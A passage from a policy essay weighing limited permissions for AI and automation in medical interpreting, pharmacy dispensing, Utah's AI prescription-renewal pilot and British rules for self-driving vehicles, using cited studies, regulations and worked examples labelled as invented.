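harms per 1,000, which is more than AI's 10 once *m* is above 0.2.

In general, if *h* is the rate of harm with a professional, *a* the rate with AI and *n* the rate with nobody, AI does better once

*m* > (*a* − *h*) / (*n* − *h*)

provided that *n* is higher than *a*. With *h* at 5 and *a* at 10, the threshold changes quickly as *n* changes.

| Harms per 1,000 with nobody | Share of conversations a professional must miss before AI does better |
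|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | AI never does better |
| 15 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |

The figures from Flores and colleagues show how uncertain *n* is. Suppose, crudely, that harm is proportional to the share of errors that could affect care. That share was 12% for professional interpreters as a whole and 20% for visits with no interpreter, which would put *n* at about 8, and AI would never do better, however many conversations the interpreters missed. If the hospital's interpreters all had at least 100 hours of training, their share would be 2%, *n* would be 50, and AI would do better once they missed 11% of conversations. So, given the same rate of harm when an interpreter is there, a hospital with excellent interpreters who are often absent has more to gain from AI than one with mediocre interpreters.

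If an untrained relative interprets in half of the conversations without a professional, and those conversations cause 15 harms per 1,000, the average without a professional falls from 30 to 22.5 per 1,000. The threshold then rises from 20% to about 29%.

Language matters even more. If the software causes 25 harms per 1,000 conversations in Somali instead of 10, professionals would have to be absent from 80% of Somali conversations before the software did better overall. That may be true of some small languages in some hospitals, but a hospital would have to show it for each language.

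An average over the whole day can mislead in the same way. A hospital whose interpreters are absent from 20% of critical conversations might lack them for 5% during the day and 60% at night. The present service would then cause about 6 harms per 1,000 conversations by day and 20 at night, while AI would cause 10 at either time.

As in the earlier version, the hospital does better to keep its interpreters and use software only when no interpreter is available. If interpreters are absent 20% of the time, this leads to 6 harms per 1,000, compared with 10 for either using AI everywhere or keeping the present service.

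### Whether the shortage would become permanent

Critics object that this reasoning takes the shortage of interpreters as given. Julli Jaramillo, an editor at the American association of court interpreters, asks in *What's Going On in Our Field Right Now?* (2026) whether courts' responses to the shortage are improving access or "changing what we accept as enough". If a hospital may use AI whenever no interpreter is available, it has less reason to recruit. Interpreters then get fewer bookings, some leave and fewer people train. Interpreters are unavailable more often, so the calculation favours AI by a wider margin each year even if the software never improves.

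Money and effort can reduce interpreter shortages. California's courts expanded civil interpreting quickly after 2015, but they still pay interpreters below federal levels. Candidates for certification must pass all four parts of an oral examination in one sitting, a rule the 2025 study suggests relaxing. In the latest survey, only 16 courts reported lending their employed interpreters to other counties by video. A hospital or court that hasn't tried such measures can't fairly treat its shortage as a given when judging AI.

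More interpreting can pay for itself. Karliner and colleagues (2017), in *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates*, studied a hospital that put a telephone link to professional interpreters at every bedside. Fewer patients with limited English were readmitted. Youdelman and de Kervor cite an estimated saving of $161,404 a month after the cost of the interpreters.

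Recruitment has limits, though. Terence Bruiniers, then a California appeal judge, told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that there would never be enough qualified interpreters in enough languages for every courtroom. Even if recruitment improves the service in five years, that won't help somebody who faces eviction this week.

With the invented figures, this side effect would make AI the more harmful policy only if absences were more than five times what they would have been without it. Suppose that without AI the hospital would recruit until professionals missed only 5% of critical conversations. It would then cause 5 + 25 × 0.05 = 6.25 harms per 1,000. If it instead used AI to fill the gaps and stopped recruiting, absences would stay at 20% and it would cause 6, so a permanent shortage with AI would be slightly less harmful than the recruitment drive. If AI also drove interpreters away and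 absences rose to 40%, the hospital would cause 7, which is more than it would have caused without AI.

For Somali, where the software causes 25 harms per 1,000, the margin almost disappears. Filling the gaps with AI is then worse than recruiting if it raises absences by more than a quarter. The objection is strongest for languages that software handles badly, where a hospital that stopped looking for interpreters would do the most damage.

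The best policy on these figures is to recruit professional interpreters and use AI for the conversations they still can't cover. This policy causes 5.25 harms per 1,000 in the first case. A regulator could push hospitals towards it by making them record, for each language, how often a professional interpreted before and after the software arrived. If that share falls, allowing AI when no professional is available is helping to make professionals less available.

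## Whether a permission stays where it was granted: pharmacy

A hospital that uses AI only where it has no interpreter depends on its staff to keep to that limit. Pharmacies have more experience with such limits because they have been automating their work one step at a time for decades. Some of those limits have held, but staff have found ways around others.

### What machines do in a pharmacy

In Wisconsin, a pharmacist first reviews each order against the patient's record for problems such as allergies, an unreasonable dose, interactions with other drugs and signs of misuse. Someone then picks, counts and labels the drug. The product check then confirms that the package holds the right, unexpired drug in the right strength and form. Finally, a pharmacist explains any new or changed drug to the patient. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Chapter Phar 7 Pharmacy Practice* sets out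 these steps.

Machines already do much of the picking. Robots fetch packages from the shelves, and locked cabinets on hospital wards release drugs to nurses. Software also screens orders for drug interactions, but a pharmacist still has to complete the review. Wisconsin doesn't let even a trained technician complete that review or counsel the patient.

The state lets a machine take over the product check, which only verifies that the package matches the order. Reviewing the order means deciding whether the patient should take the drug. A machine could therefore check every package perfectly and still pass a drug that harms the patient if the doctor ordered the wrong one.

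### Wisconsin's rule for machines

Section Phar 7.55 allows a machine that reads barcodes or similar codes to do the product check in a pharmacist's place. The machine must first check at least 2,500 products with at least 99.8% accuracy, or no more than five mistakes in 2,500, while a pharmacist audits every check.

Even after passing the test, the machine may check a drug only under certain conditions. The drug must be in its maker's original package, or in one whose label a pharmacist has verified. A pharmacist must have reviewed the order, and someone the institution authorises to administer drugs must give it to the patient. So the machine may check a tablet that a nurse will give to a hospital patient, but not the same tablet if the patient will collect it from a local pharmacy after going home.

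Section Phar 7.14 (current wording on the Wisconsin Legislature's website) also lets technicians do the product check. Technicians need fewer practice checks than a machine and may work in more places, but pharmacists keep auditing them.

| | Machine (Phar 7.55) | Technician (Phar 7.14) |
|---|---|---|
| Audited checks before working alone | 2,500 | 500, over at least five days |
| Accuracy required | 99.8% | 99.8% |
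| Where it applies | Institutions | Institutions and community pharmacies |
| Continuing audit | None required | At least 5% of checks |
| New test | After a software upgrade or non-standard servicing | If accuracy over 12 months falls below 99.8%, or after six months without checking |

In a community pharmacy, a technician may check a drug only if someone who isn't a pharmacist could also confirm that it is the right one. They could do this if the drug is in its maker's packaging or the label describes what the tablet looks like. Otherwise, the pharmacist must show the patient the drug and provide a written description.

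Having no continuing audit for machines makes sense for a barcode reader, which does the same thing every time until somebody changes it. It would make less sense for an AI model, because the mix of cases it handles can change even if the software doesn't.

### The person after the machine

Both rules rely on a later check. On a ward, the nurse can notice that a tablet isn't the one on the chart, and at home the patient can compare it with the label. Neither is likely to know that the drug interacts badly with another one, which helps explain why Wisconsin keeps a pharmacist for the review.

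This doesn't explain why machines can't work in community pharmacies. A patient who reads the label could catch a machine's mistake as easily as a technician's, and a patient who has dementia or can't read an English label is unlikely to catch either. The board may have been more cautious about machines. Another possible reason is that a barcode reader identifies the package without seeing the tablets inside, whereas a technician might notice that they look wrong.

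Later checks miss some errors. In *How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?* (2006), Cina and colleagues examined about 140,000 doses that technicians had filled in a hospital pharmacy. The technicians had made errors in 3.6% of the doses, and pharmacists caught 79% of those errors, so about 7.5 doses per 1,000 left the pharmacy with an error. The pharmacists' checks were therefore about 99.25% accurate at best, which would fail Wisconsin's test for a machine.

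Leape and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, found that staff at two Boston hospitals intercepted about a third of dispensing errors. At that rate, five of the 7.5 faulty doses would still reach patients. Staff intercepted only 2% of errors in administering the drug, when there was usually nobody left to notice. Both studies are old, and barcodes have since changed the work, but they give reason to doubt that the nurse is a near-certain safeguard.

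A second check also adds little if it uses the same information as the first. Suppose a pharmacy repackages tablets and puts the wrong barcode on the box. The machine and the nurse's scanner will both accept it. Wisconsin guards against this by making a pharmacist responsible for the label on anything repackaged.

### What changed in Wisconsin

The written rule still limits machines to institutions. The emergency version, which the Wisconsin Legislature published in 2019, had the same limit and required the same 2,500 checks and the same accuracy. Further amendments, which the pharmacy board signed in April 2026, did not change either product-check rule.

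Those amendments would change how pharmacies record who did each part of the final check. The Pharmacy Society of Wisconsin wanted the supervising pharmacist to be named in the record of a machine's check. The board's draft would require only the name of "the individual responsible", which is less clear when a machine did the work. The draft was still waiting for the state Attorney General in August (Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board, 2026).

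However, Wisconsin has relaxed a different limit. Until April 2026, a pharmacy could operate without a pharmacist present only in certain listed kinds of place. 2025 Wisconsin Act 168 repealed the list, so any pharmacy may now do so under remote supervision, subject to the board's rules. The Act doesn't require a pharmacy to pass a test first, although a machine must pass one. In August the board was still at an early stage of revising its rules to match the Act.

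Pharmacy practice can also change before the rules do. At its April meeting, the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board (2026) considered a scenario in which a technician prepares sterile medicines at a clinic with no licensed pharmacy. A pharmacist elsewhere approves them from photographs, and a nurse gives them to patients. The board's consultant asked whether photographs are good enough for an inspection that should find stray particles, leaks and cracked containers. The consultant also thought the clinic was right to involve a pharmacist rather than leave the check to a nurse. Forbidding the arrangement might therefore lead to worse checks in some clinics.

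### Robots, barcodes and cabinets

Dispensing machines generally reduce errors when staff use them as intended. *Robotic dispensing improves patient safety, inventory management, and staff satisfaction in an outpatient hospital pharmacy* (Rodriguez-Gonzalez et al., 2019) reports that dispensing errors fell from 1.3% to 0.6% with a robot in a Spanish hospital's outpatient pharmacy. *Automated Drug Dispensing System Reduces Medication Errors in an Intensive Care Setting* (Chapuis et al., 2010) reports that errors in a French intensive care unit fell from 20.4% to 13.5% of opportunities for error after the hospital installed an automated cabinet, but barely changed in a comparison unit.

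Barcodes help at the bedside too. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), Poon and colleagues watched nurses give about 14,000 doses at a Boston hospital. Leaving aside doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without barcode scanning and 6.8% on units with it. Potentially harmful errors were about half as common with scanning.

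An earlier study of the same hospital's pharmacy, *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events before and after Implementing Bar Code Technology in the Pharmacy* (2006), is more relevant to leakage. Poon and colleagues compared three ways of using barcodes. In the two that required staff to scan every dose, the errors that scanning was meant to prevent fell by 93% to 96%. In the third, which let staff leave some doses unscanned, those errors fell by only 60%, and the potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common as before barcodes. The three processes also handled different drugs, so the unscanned doses may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hospital that expected a 95% reduction from buying the scanners would have been badly wrong about the third process.

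Nurses sometimes skip scans even when the rules require them. Koppel and colleagues (2008) identified 15 ways in which hospital staff worked around the scanners, in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes so they could scan a patient without going to the bed. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medicines they recorded. They often had understandable reasons, such as a smudged barcode, a flat battery or a patient who needed a drug immediately. A hospital can't remove those reasons by telling staff to follow the rules, and many of the overrides probably did no harm.

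### The override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. A nurse typed "VE" into a medicine cabinet, but the sedative didn't appear because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse then used the override, which lets staff take drugs that a pharmacist hasn't approved for the patient. She typed the same two letters and took the first match. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, and the patient died the next day.

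The hospital had both of the people Wisconsin's rule relies on. Federal inspectors found that a pharmacist had already approved the sedative, and a nurse authorized to give drugs was there to administer it. But the override bypassed the pharmacist's review, leaving only the nurse to check the drug she had chosen. While talking to a colleague she was training, she missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. A barcode scan might have stopped her, but the imaging department had no scanner.

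Hospitals have overrides because a patient in an emergency can't always wait for a pharmacist. The nurse told the state nursing board that staff at Vanderbilt used them every day because of delays between the cabinets and the hospital's record system. A hospital official later testified that the technical problems had been solved weeks before the death. If both accounts are right, staff kept using overrides out of habit after the delays had been fixed.

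A jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, but punishing one person does little to stop an emergency exception from becoming routine. The US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices has recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name during an override. The nurse would then have had to type "VERSE", which would not have brought up vecuronium, however rushed or distracted the nurse was.

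The death shows that a hospital can't assume a safeguard is in effect just because it has installed one, though a single case can't show how often such failures happen.

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a clinical decision: whether a patient should keep taking a drug. In January 2026, the company Doctronic made an agreement with the state that lets its AI renew prescriptions. A state office created in 2024 can temporarily waive rules for such trials, and this waiver lasts 12 months.

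The limits are specific enough for an auditor to check. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI handles 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and contraceptives, and the company left out all injectable drugs. Under the conditions in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. The AI must also refer complicated cases to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients pay $4 per renewal and can have a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear their request.

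Before the launch, Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its AI's treatment plans with physicians' plans in 500 urgent care cases. The plans matched 99.2% of the time, according to company figures reported in KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. But treating a new sore throat is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so the evidence on renewals had to come from the pilot's first phase.

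Accounts of the phases differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) refers to three, but leaves the details to the company's proposal. According to the state's letter, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy in phase one, every renewal soon after the AI issues it in phase two, and only a random sample in phase three. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Medical Economics describes the process by drug class, with physicians reviewing the first 250 decisions in each class before the AI renews drugs in that class on its own.

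The state's letter is the best guide to what the regulator expects, but the discrepancy matters. If physicians review every case soon after the renewal, they can phone a patient who shouldn't be taking the drug. If they review only a tenth of cases, they will miss about nine in ten mistakes.

### What the first five months found

The state published results in May 2026, while physicians were still reviewing every renewal. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that for every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 and passed 280 to a physician, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests.

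The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655 of the 720. In the other 65, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals, and neither approved the remaining 22 or so.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they might have questioned some of those. Doctors also disagree with each other about renewals, so two doctors might agree no more than 91% of the time, but the results don't include that comparison.

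The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician reading its notes might have no way to tell. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

Physicians thought 69% of the AI's referrals were appropriate and the other 31% were too cautious. That is about 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests, which take up patients' time but are less worrying than unsafe renewals. According to TechTarget, the state office welcomed the caution in a new system and wrote, about reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

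### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, the board wrote, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

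The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, by contrast, describes renewals as repetitive administrative work. Each description fits some renewals. Another 90 days of a contraceptive for a healthy 25-year-old may need only a few questions, while an antidepressant that has stopped working needs a proper conversation.

The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care, and that the state could cancel the agreement if the results were poor. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phase three, when most renewals will go out without a physician seeing them. The state also invited the board to examine the data, and the two have since formed a joint working group. In June the American College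 of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with its own concern and asked for strong safeguards.

The baseline matters here, as it did in interpreting, because a busy clinic may approve a renewal with less thought than the board describes, and some patients run out of medicine while they wait. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that obstacles to getting prescriptions account for about 30% of the problem. Even if those figures are right, the pilot would have to show that its patients take their medicine more reliably, and agreement between the AI and a physician doesn't show that.

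The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a related comparison when it considers whether to require access to a patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of that access against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. If clinicians often decide without the full record, requiring the AI to have it would hold software to a higher standard than people. But a doctor who knows the patient may remember something that isn't in the notes, which the AI can't do.

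### Adding drugs, and more companies

Pavelle said the original list of drugs was "very conservative" and that Doctronic would like to add some injectables, including diabetes drugs, once it has shown that the system is safe. Under the agreement's general terms, the director of the state office can give written approval for changes to the company's proposal after consulting the licensing division, but those terms don't specify a test that a new drug must pass. If physicians do review 250 decisions in each class, adding a class would produce some new evidence, but adding a drug to a class that had already passed might not.

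The system may also change within its existing list. After physicians called some referrals too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning could also remove referrals that patients needed. If, per 1,000 requests, it removed all 87 unnecessary referrals and one necessary referral for every three unnecessary ones, another 29 patients would miss a physician's attention. No one could detect this from results collected before the change. Wisconsin requires a pharmacy to retest its barcode machine after a software upgrade, and Utah could require the same of Doctronic.

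Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 Utah had pilots with three more companies (Legion Health, Nolla and August AI) and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion's pilot lets AI renew maintenance drugs in mental health care for 12 months. The Utah Department of Commerce explains the pilot by noting that most of the state's counties have too few mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

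That is a reason to try AI, but it isn't evidence that Legion's system works. The state presents the pilot as a way to collect such evidence before changing the law permanently. Doctronic's results can't show whether Legion's system works, because they come from different software. Each new company therefore needs its own period of full review, and approving a fifth company because four are operating would be leakage by the regulator.

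### How much leakage a limited permission can stand

A limited permission can survive some leakage. Suppose the invented hospital's software causes 20 harms per 1,000 critical encounters, instead of the original 10. The hospital permits it only in routine encounters, but staff use it in a share *L* of critical ones anyway. Total harms per 1,000 encounters are then:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × [5(1 − *L*) + 20*L*] = 1.4 + 1.5*L*

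Using only human interpreters causes 2.3 harms per 1,000. The limited permission causes fewer only while *L*, the share of critical encounters that leak to the software, is below 0.6. If all of them leak, it causes 2.9, and the hospital would have done better to refuse the permission. At the original rate of 10, there was no such limit on *L*.

If critical harms again have weight *w*, the limit falls to 0.6/*w*. The table shows the largest share of critical encounters that can leak before refusal becomes the better policy.

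| AI harms per 1,000 critical encounters | All harms equal | Critical harms count three times | Critical harms count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No limit | 60% | 18% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% | 6% |
| 30 | 36% | 12% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 20% | 6.7% | 2% |

Utah's results give a rough idea of how many cases software will miss when it decides which ones need a human. Out of every 1,000 cases, the AI correctly passed about 193 to a physician and recommended renewal in another 65 where the first reviewer wanted more information. If the first reviewers were right, the AI would have missed about a quarter of the 258 cases that needed a physician. If only the 22 cases that neither physician approved count as mistakes, it would have missed about a tenth.

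The limits for renewals would differ from the hospital's because the harms are different, and most of those 65 patients would probably not have been harmed. But leakage of 10% to 25% is enough to change the decision in several rows of the table. A physician now catches these cases before the prescription goes out, and phase three would remove that protection for most patients.

A downstream check makes leakage less harmful. If a later check halved the harm from both interpreters and software in critical encounters, each leaked encounter would add half as much harm. With the software's rate starting at 20 and all harms counting equally, the limited permission would then beat refusal even if every critical encounter leaked. With critical harms counting ten times as much, the limit on leakage would rise from 6% to 12%. Live interpreting rarely has such a check, so a hospital has to control leakage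 more tightly than a pharmacy whose drugs are checked by a nurse.

The hospital also can't measure leakage from the software's log alone, because the log records how often staff used the software but not how many critical encounters took place without it. To find the share that leaked, the hospital would need to sample critical encounters, such as those with signed surgical consent forms, and check who or what interpreted each one.

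## Whether a good average hides people made worse off: self-driving vehicles

A dispensing machine's mistake harms the patient who takes the drug, but a self-driving car can also injure people who never chose to ride in it, so its passengers may gain while pedestrians lose. Britain is working out how to deal with this before it starts authorising driverless cars under its new law. Its draft rules are more explicit about which standard applies than the rules for interpreting or pharmacy are.

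### Three options and two aims

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing self-driving vehicles and reported in January 2022. They consulted on three possible standards, which the government lists in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*. A self-driving vehicle could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
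- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The third option is close to the average-use standard. The second is the strictest, because it describes a driver who never causes a crash, so any crash that was the vehicle's fault would count against the vehicle. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore did not choose a standard themselves and recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish one.

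The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has two aims, which draw on the first and third options. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the roads should become safer overall. A vehicle could meet either aim and fail the other. Suppose people in a town drive 100 million miles a year and injure someone once every million miles. Self-driving cars are then introduced that injure people half as often per mile, which matches a careful and competent driver. They replace 20 million of the miles people drove, but they also add 50 million new miles, partly because people stop taking the bus. Injuries rise from 100 to 115 a year, so the cars meet the first aim but fail the second.

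The Act allows the government to set a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft requires only an equivalent level. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that inventing one would make Britain's rules inconsistent with international ones. It also argues that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits, which is the reasoning behind RAND's model of delay.

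"Careful and competent" is hard to define. Members of the public in government workshops described it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, has in mind someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British draft also relies on behaviour. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers, making the roads safer. The Act requires the transport secretary to check this prediction in a yearly report.

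### An average, a floor and a limit

Four of the ten draft principles do most to determine who and what the government will look at when it judges a vehicle.

| Principle | What the vehicle should do | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Average use with a group floor |
| 7 | Interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision | Hardest setting, in part |
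| 9 | Drive itself only within the limits it was designed for | Setting by setting |
| 10 | Suit the territory, with comparisons drawn from similar places and careful British drivers | None, but it decides what the others compare |

Principle 6 is weaker than the government's explanation of the draft suggests. The government wrote that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle rules out only "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If pedestrians' risk rose by 2% while everyone else's fell by half, the vehicle would fail the standard in the explanation but might meet the one in the principle.

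The draft also leaves open what the increase must be in proportion to. Suppose motorcyclists face 20 times as much risk per mile as car occupants. A 5% increase for motorcyclists then adds as much risk per mile as a doubling for car occupants. An official comparing percentages would worry about the car occupants, while one comparing the number of people hurt per mile would treat the two changes as equally serious.

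Principle 7 mentions children, older adults and disabled people, whom the hardest-setting standard protects, but it doesn't keep a vehicle off the road until it can deal with all of them. MPs discussed blind pedestrians while the Act was still a bill, in Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2024). One member pointed out that blind people learn to keep to kerbs and corners, doubted that a self-driving car would know this, and wanted the standard to be as high as possible. The minister, Anthony Browne, agreed that the vehicles probably couldn't yet tell a blind pedestrian from a sighted one, and said that later consultation would settle what "careful and competent" meant. A careful human driver slows down on seeing a white cane, so a car that can't recognise one arguably falls short of that standard already.

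Principle 9 contains two parts of a workable divided permission, a boundary and a plan for when the vehicle may be about to cross it. But the developer sets the boundary and can make it very wide. A permission for all of a city's streets in dry weather covers both an empty ring road and the street outside a primary school at half past three, and Principle 9 doesn't require separate evidence for each.

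Strength on one of the ten principles could also make up for weakness on another, because the Act requires the transport secretary only to have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Officials can check operating limits before they authorise a vehicle, but they can't see how British cyclists have fared until the vehicles have been on British roads for some time. In practice, the setting limit therefore applies mostly before release, and the average and the floor apply mostly afterwards.

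### Responses to the British proposals

The group floor came partly from an earlier call for evidence in 2025, which drew 80 responses. The government's summary, also called *Automated vehicles*, reports that many respondents wanted every kind of road user to become safer and did not think a better average was enough. Of the 59 who answered a question about including a principle on equality and fairness, 85% were in favour. Some opponents thought the international rules already covered fairness, or that it had nothing to do with road safety.

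Respondents worried that sensors might miss children because they are short, or fail to recognise wheelchairs, guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways. There was also concern that self-driving cars, which vary less than human drivers do, might consistently get the same situation wrong. No organisation that responded classed itself as a disability group, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a principle meant partly to protect disabled people.

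The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British charity, warned in *Automated vehicles*, its September 2025 response to the same call, that "aggregate comparisons risk masking important differences" among human drivers, whose performance depends on experience, impairment and road conditions. It also asked for collision rates broken down by type of road user, to show whether any group suffers disproportionate harm. It argued that a careful human driver should be "a floor, not a ceiling" for automated vehicles, which do not get tired.

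RoSPA raised another way good casualty figures could mislead. If people stop walking or cycling because they are afraid of self-driving cars, fewer of them will be hit, and the figures would improve even though those people are worse off. A regulator would have to count journeys as well as injuries to notice this.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supported the principles but wanted clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). A car that met every principle when new could fail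 several after a bad windscreen repair.

MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, when the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the government would keep monitoring them once they were in use. The principles were still a draft two days later. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

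### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the international rules that British ministers want to match. They require an automated driving system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their tests are credible, monitor the vehicles in use and store safety data on board, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described a draft that would make manufacturers state a system's operating limits by place, road type, weather and the other road users it can handle.

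UN News expected the rules to come into force about a month after the vote, but the formal timetable for the regulation that Britain would apply is longer. Although the forum has approved the text, it is legally still a draft. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted, and come into force, at the end of January 2027.

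The regulation describes the competent and careful driver as "a general concept". A proposed explanation in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer say how it had worked out and applied the concept in each country, and would treat no single method as better than another. One company could compare its car with a statistical model of an attentive driver, and another could list the things careful drivers do. Both cars could meet the standard without anyone being able to tell which was safer. Because the concept is general, the wording also doesn't determine whether a manufacturer must check each group of road users separately. Britain's principles 6 and 7 are more specific about this.

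### Waymo's record by type of road user

Most of the evidence on whether the average hides people made worse off comes from Waymo. The British consultation cites Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The company has since published figures for 271 million miles in five American cities. DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), an automated news summary, breaks down these newer figures by type of road user.

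| Reduction compared with human drivers | 56.7 million miles | 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing serious injury | 85% | 95% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% | 86% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% | 82% |

These are the results needed to test a group floor, and Waymo passes easily. Goodall imagined a case in which passengers gain and pedestrians lose, but that has not happened in these cities. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, notes that pedestrians and cyclists gained more than people did on average.

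Motorcyclists gained least of the three groups. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo turning right out of a queue of traffic on the Old Kent Road in London collided with an oncoming motorbike. The crash proves very little, since an 82% reduction still leaves some crashes with motorcyclists, but O'Malley (2026) reports in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History* that many people online took it as conclusive proof that the cars were dangerous. The American figures also don't prove that motorcyclists will be safer in London, where they ride on the left and often between lanes of slow traffic.

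Waymo also reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). By those figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo had about 185. That is roughly three injury crashes avoided per million miles.

### Which drivers, and which roads

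Researchers have to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on those same journeys. For the peer-reviewed study, Waymo's researchers started from police records in the same areas and left out motorways, where the company was not yet carrying passengers without a driver. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most. They also raised the human injury figures, because many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own. These adjustments are all reasonable, but they affect the result.

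Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo, which has an interest in the result, chose the cities and the pace of expansion. Peer review and public crash reports make fabrication unlikely, but they don't rule out choices that favour Waymo. An independent study by IIHS, which American insurers fund, found a smaller reduction of 68%, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The two studies count different kinds of crash, so their results don't contradict each other.

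That figure combines cities as different as Phoenix (76%) and San Francisco (35%), and the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

Under Principle 10, Britain would judge such evidence more strictly, because the human drivers in the comparison should be "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The American benchmarks include all drivers. Suppose that drunk, distracted and law-breaking drivers cover a tenth of the miles and have half of the crashes. Careful drivers then have half of the crashes over nine-tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56% of the average. Waymo's rate in Phoenix is 24% of the average, less than half the careful drivers' rate. In San Francisco it is 65%, about 17% higher than the careful drivers' rate. With these invented proportions, Waymo's cars would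 meet the British standard in Phoenix but not in San Francisco.

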